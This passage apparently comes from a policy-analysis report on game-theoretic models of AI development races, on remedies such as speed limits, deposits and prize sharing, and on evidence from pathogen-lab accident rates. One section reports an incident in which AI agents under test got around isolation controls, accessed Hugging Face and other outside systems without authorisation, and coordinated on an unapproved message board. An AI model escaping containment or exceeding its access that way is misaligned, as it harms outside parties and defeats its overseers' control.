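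The leader may also use a risky version earlier than it otherwise would, because winning soon removes the laggard's chance to cause a disaster. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a leader can wait for its rival without worrying that the rival will cause one.

Their model also shows how a partial safety improvement can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example, e = 0.3 and one state is ahead. If using the most capable version available to a state has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster per attempt, both states always use their most capable versions. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses the technology until the laggard catches up, and both then choose a safer version. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the overall risk. This comparison uses the safest equilibrium in each case, so actual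 behaviour could be riskier at either level.

### What rivals know about each other's capabilities

Knowing a rival's capability can reduce competition or intensify it. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which two states know neither state's capability, only their own, or both. When both are known, the states compete less if their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety sharply to get ahead if they are close.

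Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues made the race perfectly decisive, so the better-performing team always won, and found that public information could be the most dangerous. In the published version, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

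*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), gives a numerical example in which capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, safety ranges from 0 to 1, and a rival's victory is 90% as bad as a disaster. A state that lowers its safety by 0.1 multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.1m), where m is a decisiveness parameter. Public information is the more dangerous case only when m is above about 6, the level at which this cut in safety multiplies the odds by 1.8. The draft also proves that the case in which states don't know even their own capabilities is never more dangerous than the other two, but states can hardly choose to be that ignorant.

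In the main model, only the winner's safety affects the risk. When the loser's safety counts too, the race becomes more dangerous, partly because of the public-good effect described earlier and partly, according to Emery and colleagues, because losers tend to be the less capable states, which take fewer safety precautions.

Each state in this model chooses its safety level only once, so publishing capabilities can change how hard the states compete but can't let one state slow down in response to the other. Being able to slow down in response is the main benefit of openness in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities.

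## Which rules and payments lower the total hazard

A remedy can slow every developer at once or change what each one gains by hurrying. The table lists the main proposals in terms of the two-rate race, where W is the winner's payoff, L is the loser's payoff, and m is the catastrophe rate per unit of effort.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Common speed limit | Every developer's effort | Each developer gains by secretly exceeding it |
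| Charge or liability for harm | Adds a cost to effort | Nobody can collect after a catastrophe |
| Prize sharing | Narrows the gap between W and L | The winner may refuse to pay |
| Safety requirements | Lowers m | Developers respond by going faster |
| Open research | Removes the lead that extra effort would bring | Rivals outside the agreement get the findings too |
| Knowledge in return for restraint | Raises the laggard's payoff from stopping | It may fail if the laggard is too close or too far behind |
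| Fees on cooperation between developers | Pays for research that lowers m | The research may also speed up the race |

### A limit for one developer or for all

In Gan's scenario, a rule that cut all three developers' research shares from 50% to 0.06% would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one developer adopted the lower share, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%.

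| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' response | Risk if only one holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each row, one developer's restraint achieves less than a third of what the same limit would achieve if every developer followed it. At a share of 0.06%, the restrained developer finishes about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. If each business is worth 100 without the prize, Gan's payoff formula implies that the restrained developer's expected payoff falls from 48 to about 38, while each rival's rises from the same starting point to just over 100.

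When one developer holds back, its rivals don't always slow down too. Each rival's chance of winning rises, which has two opposite effects on its incentive to hurry. A one-month lead changes a developer's chance of winning most when that chance is near one half, so a rival whose chance rises from a third towards a half gains more by hurrying. But the rival also expects a larger payoff, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe.

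The second effect is stronger if the prize is large compared with the rest of the business. Gan finds that when one developer takes a small step back from an equal race, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each developer's business, where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is worth less. With three developers, the threshold is three times the business, which is the value in the scenario, so rivals don't respond to a small step back. With four developers, the threshold is eight times, so the same prize would make rivals speed up. With only two developers, the rival always slows down.

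A common limit avoids this problem, but each developer would gain by secretly returning to full speed, so the limit depends on detecting violations and enforcing compliance. It would also have to last for years to have its full effect. If the limit may delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best common share is 7.7%, and the risk falls only to 47%.

Competition law may be another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors. Gan points to US Department of Justice guidance that has officials weigh the effects of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting instead of treating them as automatically illegal. The model contains no prices or customer demand, so it can't be used to show that exempting a speed limit from competition law would be harmless.

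### Charging for the harm to others

A charge equal to the harm that a developer does to others would leave it free to choose its speed, but make it count that harm. Suppose that one of two developers in the two-rate race is deciding whether to race, and that its rival's position would be worth V_j if it didn't. One unit of effort causes a catastrophe at rate m, which costs the rival V_j + D. It also brings success at rate a, which leaves the rival with L instead of V_j. The expected harm to the rival is therefore

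m·(V_j + D) + a·(V_j − L)

a year for as long as the race lasts. The first part is the hazard externality, and the second is the rival's lost prize.

In the example with q = 0.6, W = 100, L = 20 and D = 0, V_j is 50 if the rival has stopped and 58.1 if it is racing. The table compares the resulting charges with the smallest charge that would make stopping better.

| Charge per year of racing | Rival has stopped | Rival is racing |
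|---|---|---|
| For the added hazard | 3.33 | 3.87 |
| For the rival's lost prize | 3.00 | 3.81 |
| For both | 6.33 | 7.68 |
| Smallest charge that makes stopping better | 1.67 | 6.77 |

A charge for the hazard alone makes a developer stop if its rival has stopped, but not if its rival is racing. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust. Only the charge for both kinds of harm makes stopping the better choice whatever the rival does. Gan's model gives a similar result. Making developers count the full hazard to the industry, while leaving the contest for the prize in place, lowers the risk from 75% only to 33%, not to 6%.

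Charging companies for the prize their rivals lose is hard to defend as a general policy, because they would have to pay for beating competitors, which is often how customers get better products. Prize sharing addresses the same incentive without punishing success.

Neither charge includes harm to the public. If a catastrophe would also cost the public 1,000, the annual hazard charge would rise by 67. A lone racer in this example expects only about 12 a year from its income and its chance of the prize, so a charge that large would effectively ban racing.

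### Why the payment has to come first

A court could in principle replace the yearly charge with liability. A developer that caused a catastrophe would owe its rival V_j + D, and the expected cost would be the same as under the charge. But a developer with nothing left can't pay, and a large enough catastrophe would leave no court to order payment and perhaps no victims to receive it. Liability would not deter a developer that expects this.

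A charge paid in advance avoids that problem, but to set it the regulator has to know m, which is probably the least certain number in the model. If the regulator believes the hazard is a tenth of its true level, it charges a tenth of the right amount, and in the example even a lone racer would keep going. Liability after a smaller accident doesn't require an estimate of m, because the harm can be measured once it has happened.

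*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that whoever deploys artificial general intelligence first should deposit money beforehand, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. The developer would forfeit the deposit for deploying the system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. The penalty would therefore apply before any catastrophe, while someone could still collect the money.

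In Tan's two-player game, the leader waits until deployment is worthwhile for both players together only if the deposit is at least 2D. The other player's loss is D, but the cancellation effect makes the leader ignore its own loss too, so the deposit has to cover both. In the two-rate race, a developer's own effort adds hazard, so the developer already takes part of its own loss into account, and the charge needs to cover only the harm to others.

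With a deployment cost of 12, a 0.6 chance that the technology is safe and D = 100, the required deposit is 200. It raises the value above which a player prefers leading to following from 20 to 153.3, which is also the planner's threshold. Players may still deploy at an expected loss, because they now also risk the deposit. At a value of 160, for example, leading has an expected payoff of −36 and following −40. But if we count the forfeited money as a transfer, the two players and its recipient have a combined expected gain of 4.

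The figure of 2D applies if the leader loses the deposit only when the system proves unsafe. If the leader loses it for any uncertified deployment, as Tan's description of the trigger implies, a deposit of 80 would be enough in this example. A certified developer would then pay nothing, so the result would depend on whether the certifiers could tell safe from unsafe systems.

Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit still helps, because each additional unit raises the threshold for going first. Deposits are most useful against severe accidents that society would survive, where D is finite. But a player that expects the winner to dominate all others may think winning is worth even a very large deposit.

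### Sharing the prize

Prize sharing reduces the advantage of winning over losing. The table shows three ways to divide the combined prize of 120 in the two-rate example.

| Winner's payoff W | Loser's payoff L | Better choice if the rival has stopped | Better choice if the rival is racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | Race | Race |
| 80 | 40 | Stop | Race |
| 60 | 60 | Stop | Stop |

Moderate sharing turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust, in which each developer does better by stopping only if its rival stops too. Equal sharing solves this problem by making stopping better even if the rival races. When W = L = 60, a developer whose rival races gets 38.7 by stopping and 37.5 by racing. Stopping is at least as good as racing against such a rival only if the winner's payoff is 62.5 or less, so the division must be nearly equal.

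Equal sharing wouldn't prevent the development of a much safer technology. At q = 0.9, both developers would race, and each would get 53.4 instead of the 50 it would get from stopping. Each receives half of the total whatever happens, so the best choice for one is also the best for both. This depends on development being free. If it is expensive, each developer would prefer to let the other pay for it.

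That problem appears in Tan's game, where only the leader pays to deploy. With an equal split, neither player would want to go first, however valuable and safe the technology was. To raise the threshold for going first to the planner's level, the follower needs a share of

(1 − p)·D / (I + 2(1 − p)·D),

where p is the chance that the technology is safe and I is the cost of deployment. In the example this is 43.5%, and it approaches one half as D grows. Combining the two remedies makes each less demanding. If the follower received 25% of the prize, the required deposit would fall from 200 to 85.

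Gan's results suggest that partial sharing could also lower the risk substantially, from 75% to 49% if the developers divided half of the prize equally and competed only for the rest. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters more for winning. Sharing the prize doesn't change how much a lead affects the chance of winning, but it makes winning worth less.

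### Would developers sign a windfall clause?

A windfall clause is a promise to donate a large part of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues add one to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which only the winner's safety matters. If the winner must give away much of its profit, firms lose less when a rival wins, so they skimp less on safety.

Whether firms sign depends on how much they dislike the donations. Bova and colleagues score this dislike from 0, where a donation is as good as keeping the money, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster. In the earlier case of three firms with maximum capability μ = 2, full enmity and public knowledge of everyone's capabilities, the risk of disaster was 53%. Without the pledge, each firm's expected payoff is 0.16, compared with 1 for winning safely. If all three pledge their entire windfall, the risk falls to zero and each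 receives 1 minus its dislike score. They therefore gain by signing if their scores are below 0.84.

In a milder race between two firms with half the enmity, the limit is about 40%. Signing is more attractive in more dangerous races, because firms have less to lose by giving up the prize.

A firm that already knows it is leading may also sign the pledge. Suppose a close rival has pushed the leader's safety level down to 0.6, and the leader regards donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. A pledge by all firms of 53% of the prize would be enough to restore full safety, and would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.79. A leader so far ahead that it already chooses full safety gains nothing by signing.

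Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only after every competitor has signed, so that no firm can benefit from the safer race without giving anything up. They also find that firms would rarely want to leave during the race. The winner might still refuse to pay afterwards, because it no longer needs its rivals to be careful and may have become powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

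### Safety requirements and faster racing

A regulator could require developers to spend more of their computing power on safety. In Gan's model, this makes any given speed less dangerous but doesn't change what a developer gains by finishing earlier.

| Required safety share | Research share in the race | Risk in the race | Risk under a common speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
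| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

At a safety share of 25%, developers put all their other computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. Gan's equations imply that if research had stayed at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46%. Faster racing therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. Most of the remaining danger arises because even five times as much computing power for safety isn't enough to make an 18-month takeoff safe.

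Developers speed up because an extra month of delay removes less hazard once safety research has lowered it. They still accept that month only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 8.25%, so they stop waiting sooner. They also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. At the old speed, a 25% improvement would lower the risk from 75% to 63%, but developers increase their research share to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

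This effect is more extreme in the two-rate race. At q = 0.4, two developers that trust each other can both stop, and neither causes a catastrophe. If a safety requirement raises q to 0.6, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, and the chance of catastrophe becomes 40%. So requiring safer technology could raise the chance of catastrophe, although it would lower that chance if the developers were going to race anyway.

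Governments could also pay for safety work instead of requiring it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), which Gan cites, studies safety subsidies together with the price of computing power. In Gan's model, a subsidy that achieved the same safety share as a requirement would speed up the race just as much if the payments didn't depend on speed. Payments that ended when a developer finished would give it some reason to delay.

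### Publishing capability research

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every developer immediately publishes its capability findings. All developers then share the same frontier, and each has the same chance of winning the prize regardless of how much research it does.

Open source also removes the hazard externality. If one developer does enough extra research to bring the shared finish forward by a month, its payoff arrives a month earlier, which is worth 0.25%, but the cumulative hazard rises by the full value of a month. With separate frontiers, it would bring forward only its own finish and add only a third of that hazard. Under open source, developers therefore choose an average research share of 0.06%, the same as under a common rule, and the risk falls to 6%. Awarding the prize by lottery with separate frontiers would lower the risk only to 12%.

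This result holds only if developers publish all their research immediately. A three-month delay would give the publishing developer up to a three-month lead, which multiplies its odds against a rival by 1.25 in Gan's scenario. A developer that keeps some research private can also get ahead, so the incentive to race returns. The model assumes publication but includes no reason for a developer to publish a finding that could win it the prize.

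Publication may also create new dangers. It would give the findings to foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, and could give them to companies that had been too far behind to compete. The calculation assigns a single hazard to the shared frontier, however many developers build on it. If each developer could cause its own accident, wider access would raise the total hazard.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

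Developers could share some knowledge without publishing everything. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), studies a bargain between two states in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. It compares this bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states receive help with civilian nuclear technology and agree not to develop nuclear weapons.

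In each period of their model, a state that does research may make a discovery, cause an accident, or both. Accidents harm both states but don't end the game, unlike the catastrophes in a hazard-rate race. The race ends when one state's knowledge passes an unknown threshold and that state develops transformative AI. Under the bargain, the leader hands over one older discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap between the states stays constant. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to acting as they would have without it.

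The bargain reduces the number of accidents because only one state does research, and it shares only technology it has already tested. Unlike a second developer in the two-rate race, the laggard mostly repeats the leader's discoveries. Unless it overtakes the leader, its research therefore adds accidents without bringing the end of the race much closer.

In this bargain, shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the agreement. Money can't replace it. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard has fallen too far behind to threaten it, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

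Whether both sides accept the bargain can depend on how far the laggard is behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both cooperate if the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. At three or more, the leader won't share because the laggard is too small a threat. This pattern arises when the stakes are high and ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would continue its research. If ordinary discoveries are less valuable, a distant laggard may give up without any bargain.

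Stafford and Trager find that the bargain doesn't require perfect monitoring, but the laggard has to accept that the leader will win. A state that regards defeat as no better than catastrophe would be unlikely to accept this. The nuclear precedent is also disputed. Stafford and Trager note that only nine countries have built nuclear weapons although about 40 could have, and they attribute this partly to civilian assistance. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* reports a debate about whether the nuclear regime has done more harm than good, in which critics object to the sharing of peaceful nuclear technology.

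### Fees from a matchmaker

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a regulator that helps developers cooperate and charges them for it. The regulator, or matchmaker, would find pairs of developers that could benefit from sharing data, computing power or technical ideas. Cooperation would speed up both, so they would pay a fee equal to the expected harm from the acceleration, and the matchmaker would spend the money on alignment research. (Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax.)

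The fee is the time by which the deal brings deployment forward, multiplied by the added risk per unit of time and by D. If a deal brings deployment forward by two months, and each lost month of safety research raises the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, the fee is 1% of D. Over time, the research should make deployment safer and shrink Tan's suicide region, the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

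Participation is voluntary, so a large fee can deter developers from joining. Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to comfortably exceed any reasonable fee, but in the formulas a more productive deal raises the gain and the fee in the same proportion, so a larger gain doesn't make the fee easier to afford. Suppose that the technology's value grows by 30% a year and that losing a year of safety research adds six percentage points of risk. Developers would then refuse every deal if D were more than five times the technology's current value. Unless the matchmaker charged less than the full harm, no developer would take part in the cases where a catastrophe would be worst.

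Closing the suicide region completely while any risk remains also requires giving the loser part of the prize. With a follower's share of 10%, a deployment cost of 12 and D = 100, the region closes only when the chance of disaster falls to 1.5%.

Some alignment research may also improve capabilities. Kapelko shows that if too much of the funded work does so, the fund can't make deployment safe before the race reaches its dangerous stage, however many deals the matchmaker arranges. In the stricter version of the model, if any of the funded work improves capabilities, adding more deals eventually becomes counterproductive. The proposed remedy is to fund only projects with little measured effect on capabilities, but for some kinds of safety research there is no agreed way to judge that effect.

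### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan's account of the text, each company agrees to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
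- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the findings

They have also agreed to meet regularly to discuss safety standards. The accord is voluntary, contains no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan notes that its text raises the possibility of turning the four layers into law later.

In the two-rate race, the accord may lower m, but it doesn't change the prize or each developer's choice of effort. Gan therefore concludes that it won't slow the race. If audits led every developer to raise its safety share to 25%, the risk would fall to 53.6%, as it would under any other safety requirement that raised the share to that level. Making the four layers legally binding would help ensure that companies carried them out, but they could still choose their speed.

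This conclusion partly follows from Gan's assumption that developers already know the hazard. If auditors found that systems were more dangerous than developers had believed, a month of delay would seem more valuable, and developers might slow down without a speed limit. Reassuring audits could have the opposite effect. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so a developer might learn about its own systems without learning whether its rivals had become more careful.

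## Evidence on the size and independence of the hazards

No AI developer has caused a catastrophe of the kind these models describe, so nobody can calculate how often one happens. The evidence concerns narrower questions, such as how often accidents occur in other dangerous research, what AI agents have already done without permission, and how people behave in simplified races. It can support or weaken a particular assumption in a model, but it isn't enough to set the model's risk of catastrophe.

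### Accidents per laboratory-year

Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens are the closest comparison to the developers in these models, because an accident at any of them could start a pandemic and US authorities collect reports of their accidents. Analysts usually give accident rates per laboratory-year, meaning one laboratory operating for one year.

In 2012, the arms-control researcher Lynn Klotz and the science journalist Edward Sylvester published an early estimate of the risk of laboratory escapes. In HuffPost's *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, they summarise it as an 80% chance that a potential pandemic pathogen would escape from at least one of 42 laboratories within 12.8 years. An 80% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.61 over about 538 laboratory-years (42 × 12.8), or 0.3% per laboratory-year. The Wire Science reports that Klotz now considers the 2012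 results out of date.

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, used US accident reports instead. Between 2004 and 2010, an average of 292 registered laboratories worked with closely regulated pathogens, which makes 2,044 laboratory-years. Four infections occurred in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Dividing 4 by 2,044 gives a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. The chance of at least one escape from N laboratories in Y years is then

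1 − (1 − 0.002)^(N×Y),

or 18% for ten laboratories over ten years. This is the sum rule applied to accidents, since 100 laboratory-years at 0.2% add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.2.

Four infections are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the reports were complete, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.5%. Klotz and Sylvester also point out that their denominator includes laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the calculated rate too low.

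Most escapes, however, do not cause a pandemic. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, report that US laboratories filed 639 release reports in the same seven years. Eleven of these, across all safety levels, involved infections, none of which caused a death or spread to anyone else.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiply the 0.2% chance of a worker infection per laboratory-year by the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic. For an influenza strain engineered to spread easily, they put this second chance at 5% to 60%, based on simulations and simple models. The result is a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

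Another estimate uses records from a US government institute whose staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 full-time worker-years. A laboratory with ten full-time workers would then have an infection rate of nearly 10% a year, roughly fifty times the rate from the national reports. The estimated rate therefore depends heavily on whether analysts count laboratories or the hours worked in them.

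More recent work has improved estimates of the second factor more than the first. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens after one laboratory worker catches a virus resembling the early form of SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, at least 50 people became infected within 100 days in 42% of the simulations. Weekly testing of laboratory staff reduced this to 20–30%, depending on how sensitive the test was and how quickly infected people were isolated. The model takes the first infection as given, so it can't be used to estimate how often such infections occur.

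Another approach is to count the pandemics themselves. The forum post *forecasting accidentally caused pandemics* compares the one or two pandemics that research may already have caused with the amount of risky research done so far. This avoids multiplying several uncertain factors, but a rate estimated from a single event is very imprecise. If research has caused one pandemic, the expected number could have been anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6.

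### One in 500 or one in a million

The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory studies how influenza spreads between ferrets, objected that these averages ignore the precautions at individual laboratories. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, notes that none of the US infections involved a virus. He starts from the infection rate in the US data, which cover roughly 70,000 worker-years, and reduces it for each of his own laboratory's safeguards.

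| Step in the calculation | Assumed reduction | Infections per worker-year |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infection in the US data | None | Below 14 in a million |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | By a factor of 10 | Below 1.4 in a million |
| Vaccination | By 65% | Below 0.5 in a million |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | By 80% | Below 0.1 in a million |

Fouchier estimates that his laboratory, with ten workers, would have fewer than one infection in a million years. He assumes that vaccines, drugs and quarantine would make an infected worker much less likely to infect others. He lowers the estimate further because the virus is adapted to ferrets, and concludes that an infection that spreads would occur less than once in 33 billion years.

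Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, answer that seeing no viral infections doesn't show the rate is negligible. If the true rate were 0.15% per laboratory-year (3/2,044), there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 2,044 laboratory-years. The data therefore can't rule out a viral infection rate almost as high as the 0.2% that Fouchier rejects. Lipsitch and Inglesby also call the factor of 10 arbitrary and argue that the accident reports already reflect vaccines and drugs in use at many laboratories, so Fouchier counts some of the protection twice.

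Their objection about human error bears most directly on independence. Multiplying the reductions assumes that an accident must get past each safeguard separately. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent out dangerous material they believed was harmless or uncontaminated, which bypassed all the source laboratory's safeguards at once. Multiplying the reductions from Fouchier's precautions, including those against onward spread, gives a total reduction in risk of about 1.4 million-fold. If one accident in a thousand bypassed them all, the reduction could not exceed 1,000-fold.

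According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019), human error caused 67% of potential exposures in one set of records and 79.3% in another.

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, shows how much the disagreement matters for 30 laboratories over ten years.

| Escapes per laboratory-year | Basis for the rate | Chance of at least one escape |
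|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | US accident reports | 45% |
| 0.02% | Klotz's guess for a laboratory with rigorous precautions | 5.8% |
| 0.0001% | Fouchier's calculation for his own laboratory | 0.03% |

Klotz doubts that all 30 laboratories would be as careful as Fouchier's. If 29 were, but the other had the rate from the accident reports, the chance of an escape would be 2.0%, about 67 times the figure in the last row. When separate hazards add up, even good evidence about the safest laboratory is of little use for estimating the total.

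Official assessments can disagree just as widely about a single site. Klotz and Sylvester recount that the US Department of Homeland Security first estimated a 70% chance that a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas would release a pathogen and cause an infection within 50 years. It later lowered this estimate to 0.11%, which implies a yearly hazard about 1,100 times smaller. A National Research Council committee criticised the new estimate for its optimistic assumptions about human error and its treatment of dependencies between failures.

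### What carries over to AI

The laboratory studies support adding the hazards of separate developers when their accidents have local causes, but they don't support any particular rate for AI. In Gan's main scenario, each of the three racing developers contributes a cumulative hazard of 0.462 over 18 months, or about 0.31 a year. This is 300 to 3,000 times Lipsitch and Inglesby's pandemic risk per laboratory-year. Gan's rate could still be right, because AI systems might be far more dangerous than pathogens under containment, but laboratory experience can't justify it.

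There is also no equivalent estimate for AI of the second factor, the chance that an accident becomes a catastrophe. Epidemiologists can use the behaviour of earlier diseases to estimate how far an infection would spread. The chance that an AI agent causes a catastrophe after escaping its developer's control would depend on capabilities that have no comparable record.

### The Hugging Face incident

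In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and the main cause of the incident was a model that OpenAI used only for internal research. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents accessed a Modal Labs customer's environment and a user's account at another service.

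The incident harmed outsiders during development, before anyone had won a race or released the system. This weakens the assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* that only the winner's safety matters. It also fits poorly with Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities, in which capabilities are dangerous only once a firm deploys them. But the damage was not catastrophic, so the incident doesn't show how much of the total risk comes from undeployed systems.

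About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The incident counts as roughly 700 failures in 1,200 trials if each agent is a separate trial, or as one failure in one trial if the whole evaluation is. The second count seems more reasonable because the agents coordinated, but one event is hardly enough to estimate a rate.

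Estimating a rate would also require a denominator, such as the number of similar evaluations that ended without a breach. Incident reports are a poor source for this because they concentrate on what went wrong. The agents were also working on hacking tasks with weakened safeguards, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how the same model acts in ordinary use.

The absence of a catastrophe so far sets only a loose upper limit on the hazard. Suppose five developers had each worked for four years with systems capable of causing a catastrophe. By the reasoning Lipsitch and Inglesby apply to viral infections, 20 developer-years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a hazard of up to 3/20, or 15% a year for each developer. That limit would apply only to the systems they had used during those years.

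Earlier warnings might eventually provide better data because they are more frequent than serious accidents. US laboratories filed 58 release reports for every infection. Axios reports that an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour that led to the breach began more than two months before it. So the hazard depended partly on how staff responded to warnings. Most race models leave out this response or combine it with safety research in general.

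One company's incident can't show whether accidents at different developers are independent, but shared suppliers are a reason to doubt that they are. If two developers hired the same contractor to test their models, a single mistake in the contractor's test environment could let both developers' agents reach outside systems. The mistake would act like the common shock in Marshall and Olkin's model, and adding the two developers' hazards would count the same danger twice. However, if the mistake affected one developer first, the contractor might correct it before the other ran its tests.

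### What expert probabilities assume

Modellers rely on expert judgement because they can't estimate a catastrophe rate from accident data. Gan uses 75% in the main scenario, a figure from the AI Futures Project, and repeats the calculation with 25%. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, has estimated a 25% probability that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10% for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

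Converted into cumulative hazards, these figures range from 0.05 to 1.39, a 27-fold difference. Part of that range reflects real disagreement, but the figures also cover different scenarios. The AI Futures Project's 75% is conditional on a takeoff at full speed. Samotsvety's figure covers developments up to 2100 at any pace. The survey medians are not conditional on a race, and they include futures in which governments slow development or dangerous systems never arrive.

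A person could therefore accept both the highest figure and one of the lowest. Suppose someone accepts Gan's probabilities of catastrophe, 75% in a race and 6% under a common rule, but thinks developers are only 6% likely to race. Their overall probability of catastrophe would be about 10%.

Replacing the 75% with a survey median would break Gan's calibration, which requires a full-speed risk of at least about 11.8%. It would also misuse the survey, since respondents who gave 10% may have expected developers to be more careful than they are in Gan's race.

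Experts' overall probabilities of catastrophe also reflect what they expect developers and governments to do. The catastrophe rate per unit of effort, m, is meant to describe the technology before anyone decides how to respond to it. Using an overall probability to set m can therefore count the same behaviour twice, once in the expert's estimate and again in the model's equilibrium.

### People in a race game

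Experiments can test the models' assumptions about behaviour but cannot measure the size of the hazard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a repeated game. In each round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

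Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned if they won or tied. This risk equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in participants' caution between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, although they had predicted before the experiment that a higher maximum would make participants more careful. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

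The payoffs may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the game and gives its payoffs. The leader wins a prize of 100, and each round pays 1 to both players if both choose Safe, or 2.4 to a player who chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival. If both choose Safe throughout a nine-round game, they tie and each receives 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize with a ninth of the maximum risk. The expected payoff is then 103 if the maximum is 60% and 99 if it is 90%, so the higher maximum barely changes the reward for taking a small lead.

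In a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs, the clearest influence on a participant's choice was the rival's last move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits models in which developers respond to one another's moves better than it fits models in which each developer chooses a speed once.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step further ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26% in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). The effect was smaller and not statistically significant in a version that left out players' first-round choices.

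### Language models in the same game

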